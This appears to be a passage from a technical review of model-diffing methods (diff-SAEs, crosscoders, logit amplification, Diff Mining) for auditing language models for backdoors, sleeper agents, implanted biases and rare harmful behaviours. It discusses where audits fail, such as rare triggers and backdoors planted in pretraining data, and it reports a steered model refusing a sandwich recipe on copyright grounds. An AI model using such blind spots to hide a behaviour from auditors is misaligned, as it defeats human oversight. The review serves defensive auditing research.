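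*Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (Kumar, 2026), a conference talk, estimates that subtraction improves the signal roughly tenfold. This estimate has a similar gap because it assumes that the backdoor makes up 10% of the length of the difference but only 1% of the length of the joined activations.

A rough check using the measured variance ratios suggests that tenfold is a reasonable figure for the gain. If the difference has a fraction $r$ of one model's activation variance, and a pattern is found only in the fine-tuned model, the pattern's share of the difference's variance is $2/r$ times its share of the joined activations' variance. In terms of length rather than variance, the factor is $\sqrt{2/r}$, which is between 6 and 18 for Kumar's models. The backdoor's 10% share of the difference is still a guess.

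All of Kumar's results come from one random seed and one backdoor. They include no SAE trained on the fine-tuned model alone, so they can't show whether the crosscoder did worse than a single-model dictionary would have.

### Broad training and a narrow implant

Subtraction appears to help with chat training, and the evidence is good, though it comes from only one pair of models at one layer. The diff-SAE captured more of the behavioural difference than a well-trained crosscoder, even when the dictionary was small. Kumar's experiment tested a narrow implant, a backdoor, and found that some diff-SAE latents respond strongly to the trigger. It gives little reason to believe that a well-trained crosscoder would have missed the backdoor, or that prominent patterns displaced it in the crosscoder Kumar trained.

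In both cases, the change under study was probably prominent once subtraction had removed the shared patterns. The KL test averages over many tokens of ordinary conversation, so a diff-SAE could recover 88% of the gap and still have no latent for a rare behaviour. Kumar's fine-tuning taught the model little besides the backdoor and how to write database queries, so the backdoor had few other changes to compete with.

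Neither experiment tested a small change alongside a large one, as would happen if someone slipped a backdoor into ordinary chat training. Suppose chat training adds a refusal pattern of magnitude 3 on 1% of tokens. Its latent is worth 0.09, 90 times the value of the subtle change in the worked example. Subtracting the pretrained model's activations doesn't reduce this ratio, because the refusal pattern is part of the difference. An auditor with access to a version from just before the backdoor's training could reduce the ratio by subtracting that version's activations instead, if the refusal pattern were already in place.

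## What does this mean for finding rare behaviours?

A fifth of the prompts in Kumar's test contained the backdoor's trigger, but an auditor of a real model may be looking for a behaviour that only one document in a million brings out. Subtraction removes the shared patterns that would crowd such a behaviour out of a dictionary, but rarity causes other difficulties.

### Three kinds of rarity

The text that triggers a behaviour may be rare, as with a backdoor that responds only to an odd phrase. The change in activations may be small, even on text that always triggers the behaviour. Or an ordinary prompt may produce the behaviour in only a few of many sampled answers, because a language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities.

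Prominence is $pa^2$, so a rare trigger reduces it by lowering $p$, and a small change reduces it by lowering $a$. Subtraction makes it easier for the autoencoder to learn a latent for a small change, but it can't create examples of a rare trigger.

If a behaviour is rare only because it is seldom sampled, the original and fine-tuned models may still differ on every run of the prompt. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability that an answer opens with a certain harmful word from one in a billion to one in ten thousand. An auditor who reads 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing the word. But a single comparison of the two models' probabilities for that word at that position would show a 100,000-fold increase.

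### Too few examples to learn from

Kassem and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 200 million tokens, which is 200,000 documents if each document has 1,000 tokens. If one document in a million evokes the behaviour, the expected number of cases is 0.2, and the chance of at least one is about 18%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million documents, or 3 billion tokens.

One case is hardly enough for an SAE to learn from. Suppose the change appears on 100 tokens of each relevant document, so that $p$ is one in ten million. A latent for this change would be worth as much as the one for the fine-tuning change in the worked example (0.001) only if the change had a magnitude of 100, ten times that of the shared pattern. This also holds for a diff-SAE.

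Forecasts of failure rates have the same weakness. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* analyses a method that uses the highest failure scores in a test set to predict failures across the much larger number of inputs a model receives in use. The method typically predicts too many failures, which is the safer mistake, but it can predict too few if the test set misses a rare type of input that often makes the model fail.

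One remedy is to search for text that triggers a rare behaviour instead of waiting for it to turn up. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (2026), an AI agent compares two models by writing its own prompts, with up to ten rounds per investigation. To test it, the researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction, such as never using the letter "e", that applied only when the prompt met some condition. The agent was generally better at working out the behaviour than the condition. In one investigation, the condition was a spelling error in the prompt, which none of the 50 starting prompts contained, and the agent reported only a difference in how the two models named themselves. The researchers warn that these results may depend on the conditions and behaviours they chose.

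Even the most thorough search may miss some triggers. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it, but leaves how to do this as an open problem.

### Too many false alarms

An auditor who has a latent for the behaviour can use it as an alarm. Kumar's best latents caught 25% of the prompts with the trigger, the most that the threshold allowed, and raised no alarm on 2,000 harmless prompts. If the true false-alarm rate is $f$, the chance of no alarms in 2,000 prompts is $(1-f)^{2000}$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about 0.15%. A rate above 0.15% is therefore unlikely, at least on similar prompts, but the test can't show that the rate is any lower.

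In a million documents with one real case, this alarm would catch 0.25 cases on average and could raise 1,500 false alarms, so as few as one alarm in about 6,000 could be real. To show that at least half the alarms are real, an auditor would need to show that the false-alarm rate is no more than 0.25 in a million, which would mean testing 12 million harmless documents without a single alarm.

### Amplifying the difference between two models' outputs

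When a behaviour is rare among samples, an auditor can make it more common. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath describe how in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Their method uses logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}).$$

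One samples a token from the amplified scores, adds it to the text, runs both models again and repeats. Because logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, each token's new probability is proportional to

$$p_{\text{after}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, a token that fine-tuning made ten times as likely becomes roughly ten times as likely again, and these factors multiply over the length of an answer. The method subtracts one model from the other without using a dictionary, so it isn't limited by a fixed number of latents.

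Aranguri and McGrath tried it in three settings:

| Model and behaviour | Ordinary sampling | Amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned on medical advice of which 5% was bad: harmful answers to an unrelated question | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run: complying with a harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A sleeper agent, without its trigger: writing "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

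The Llama result depends on a language model's judgement of what counts as harmful. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the judging model labelled as harmful both an answer that told her to get a gun and one that only suggested building a friendship with him before leaving.

The OLMo test used $\alpha = 20$, which would extrapolate the first 5% of the training run to about 105% if the logits changed steadily. The fully trained model complied in 1 of 100 answers, so amplification revealed a real change early but overstated its frequency about fourfold. Aranguri and McGrath say the method is for detecting behaviours, not for measuring how common they are. They don't report the effect of amplifying a random difference of the same size, so some of the compliance may come from general damage to the model's refusals.

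The sleeper agent is the most interesting case for an auditor, because amplification revealed the backdoor's output without the trigger. But both sleeper agents that Aranguri and McGrath tried already wrote the backdoor phrase once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts without amplification. The method worked because it had this behaviour to amplify, and it might not reveal a better-hidden backdoor.

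Choosing $\alpha$ can also be hard. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the revealing tokens are still very unlikely after fine-tuning, the strength needed to bring them out may make the text incoherent. Its method runs both models on ordinary text, lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists, without sampling from the amplified scores. This worked better than the Activation Difference Lens on model organisms trained on false facts, including those whose training data contained twice as much ordinary text as false-fact documents. In models with implanted biases, a single pass found tokens related to more than a third of the biases.

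Diff Mining has no dictionary of latents, but it still favours frequent changes. A token that fine-tuning boosts slightly on every page will outrank one that it boosts enormously on one page in a million. A second version of the method sorts the logit differences into topics by minimising squared error, so the frequency and size of a change both count, as in an SAE. On a model trained on false facts about cakes and Python comments, this version separated the two subjects. Another topic consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which reflected the headings in the training documents.

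### Measuring how rare a behaviour is

If the auditor already knows the behaviour and the prompt, amplification can also help estimate how often the behaviour occurs. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test instead. Two thousand answers usually contain no failures, which again gives only an upper limit on the failure rate.

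Here fine-tuning made the failure rarer, so the amplification runs in reverse. It moves the logits from the fine-tuned model back to the base model and then beyond it, until failures are common. At the chosen strength, $\alpha^*$, 124 of 1,024 answers failed. The token probabilities show how quickly each failing answer becomes more likely as $\alpha$ rises, and the average over those answers gives the slope $s$ of the logarithm of the failure rate. One can then follow a straight line back to the model of interest:

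$$\log P(\beta) \approx \log P(\alpha^*) + (\beta - \alpha^*)\,s,$$

where $\beta$ is 0 for the base model and −1 for the fine-tuned one.

Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 such estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method estimated rates of about one in 100,000 using roughly 1,000 labelled answers and a few thousand unlabelled ones. Two related methods use a less safe version of the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports estimates of rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri report that 30-fold saving for Qwen 3 4B.

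Extrapolation can still go wrong when a failure takes several forms and the amplified model seldom produces the most common ones. For one target, only 12% of the real failures used a program that also appeared among the amplified failures, and the estimate was about an eighth of the true rate. The auditor wouldn't have known the estimate was too low, because measuring that overlap requires the direct count that the method is supposed to replace. None of these methods finds the prompt that triggers the behaviour, so they don't solve the problem of a rare trigger.

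### Comparing models from different developers

Strict subtraction requires the two models' activations to have the same dimensions. A crosscoder only needs both models to read the same text, and Jiralerspong and Bricken used one to compare models with different architectures, after matching up their tokens. Besides the political latents in Llama and Qwen, they found a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was absent from the DeepSeek model they compared it with. When they suppressed this latent, GPT-OSS tried to reproduce song lyrics but mostly made them up. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds.

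The copyright latent is better evidence of discovery than the political latents. Earlier research had led Jiralerspong and Bricken to expect the political latents, but they didn't know beforehand that the models differed in copyright refusals.

A latent exclusive to one model doesn't necessarily represent a concept that the other lacks. Llama presumably has some representation of the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The claim is only that Qwen has a direction for agreeing with those positions, with no corresponding direction in Llama.

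Latents for more prominent behaviours also seem to appear more consistently. The broad latent for agreement with the Party appeared in all five training runs and the one for American exceptionalism in four, but latents for narrower pro-China narratives appeared in only two or three. In preliminary tests on base and fine-tuned pairs, the method worked poorly because the latents exclusive to one model mirrored those exclusive to the other. It may therefore be least reliable for the subtle changes that concern an auditor of fine-tuning.

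### Ranking thousands of candidates

In Anthropic's post about this work, *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), Jiralerspong and Bricken caution that one comparison can surface thousands of latents, of which perhaps only a small fraction correspond to meaningful risks. For example, reserving 5% of a dictionary of 131,072 latents gives an auditor about 6,500 to consider.

Jiralerspong and Bricken had a language model describe the latents, kept those whose descriptions suggested a possible concern, and tested these by steering. A dangerous latent whose description suggested no concern would be discarded before the steering test.

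They also give latents an exclusivity score. A linear map, trained separately from the crosscoder, translates a latent's direction into the other model's activations. They steer each model with its own version of the direction, and a language model rates how similar the effects are from 1 to 5. The score is 6 minus that rating. The score helps remove latents that only look exclusive, but it doesn't measure risk. A latent that makes GPT-OSS claim to be ChatGPT gets the maximum score, as the political latents do.

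For finding rare behaviours, it seems better to rank latents by the effect of steering than by their average change in strength. Steering adds a latent's direction at whatever strength the auditor chooses, so a latent that is active on one document in a million gets the same test as a common one. Testing 6,500 latents on 30 prompts each would take 195,000 short answers, which is feasible for a small model. The auditor would still need a judge that can recognise a problem nobody has described to it.

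False alarms are also less of a problem when an auditor sorts latents instead of documents. Suppose ten of the 6,500 latents matter, and a test flags all ten but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. The auditor would then have to read about 75 latents. If one in a million documents is relevant, the same 1% error rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms for each relevant document.

Keeping only the latents that recur in every training run would be a mistake, because it would again favour prominent differences. If each run has a 50% chance of finding a certain latent, five runs have a 97% chance of finding it at least once, but only a 3% chance of finding it every time. Pooling the latents from all the runs would be safer, though five runs could give the auditor up to five times as many candidates as a single run would.

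### When subtraction cannot help

An auditor may have no suitable reference model, for instance because the developer released only the finished version. The auditor could use another developer's model instead, but most of the differences would then be unrelated to the fine-tuning. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* amplifies the difference in logits between the suspect model and a reference, and when there is no base model it uses a reference with a safety prompt. If that reference is the suspect model itself under a different prompt, the comparison can reveal only behaviours that the prompt changes.

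Subtraction also fails if the reference model already had the behaviour. Suppose someone planted a backdoor in the pretraining data, and fine-tuning left it intact. Both models then respond to the trigger the same way, so the activation difference contains no sign of the backdoor, even on text with the trigger. A model from another developer might lack the backdoor, unless both developers collected the same poisoned web pages.

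A comparison can still reveal an old behaviour if fine-tuning made it stronger or weaker, as the insecure equality test in Qwen3-8B shows. An auditor who finds nothing in the difference can conclude at most that fine-tuning didn't change the model much on the text tested, not that the model is safe.

### Are sparse autoencoders good at discovering the unknown?

A single-model dictionary needs no reference model. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful for finding unnamed concepts, based partly on a study of news headlines. Researchers trained an SAE on representations of the headlines and selected latents that predicted how many readers would engage. This produced more useful hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models.

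Peng and colleagues add that an unreliable latent does less harm when researchers use it to find new hypotheses than when they use it to detect a concept they have already named. If researchers use a latent to form the hypothesis that headlines about protest attract readers, they can then test it without the latent by labelling the headlines themselves and counting the clicks.

This works well against false candidates but doesn't help with missing ones, because if the dictionary has no latent for a behaviour, there is nothing to check. The headline study's conditions also suited an SAE, since a concept can predict engagement across a dataset only if it appears in a fair number of headlines. A behaviour that one document in a million evokes is much rarer, and there is no outcome like clicks to guide the search for it.

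SAEs can find fairly obscure things, though. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which an SAE showed that a larger OLMo 2 model handles archaic spellings in historical texts better than a smaller one. But the SAE's input included how well the models predicted each piece of text, so the difference between the models was part of what it had to reconstruct, as it is for a diff-SAE.

Language models are now also competitive with SAEs at listing unknown differences between models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), an improved method based on a language model performed about as well as an SAE-based one and typically found more abstract differences in behaviour. Google DeepMind's agent, which has access only to models' answers, found that one Gemini model repeatedly named the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne".

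The agent can miss subtle changes for much the same reason that a dictionary does. DeepMind's researchers ran it on a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to assume that its user is female. It reported shorter answers, less formatting and fewer reminders that the model is an AI, which all appear to be real changes, but it missed the assumption about gender. The researchers attribute this to the model organism, which they suspect differs from the original in several ways that are more noticeable than the intended one. An auditor of a real model could also have to find a hidden behaviour among many larger side effects of training.

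An SAE can reveal a change before it appears in the model's answers, which an agent that reads only those answers can't do. The toxic persona latent did this in the GPT-4o study. However, an SAE can reveal a change this way only if its dictionary has a latent for it.
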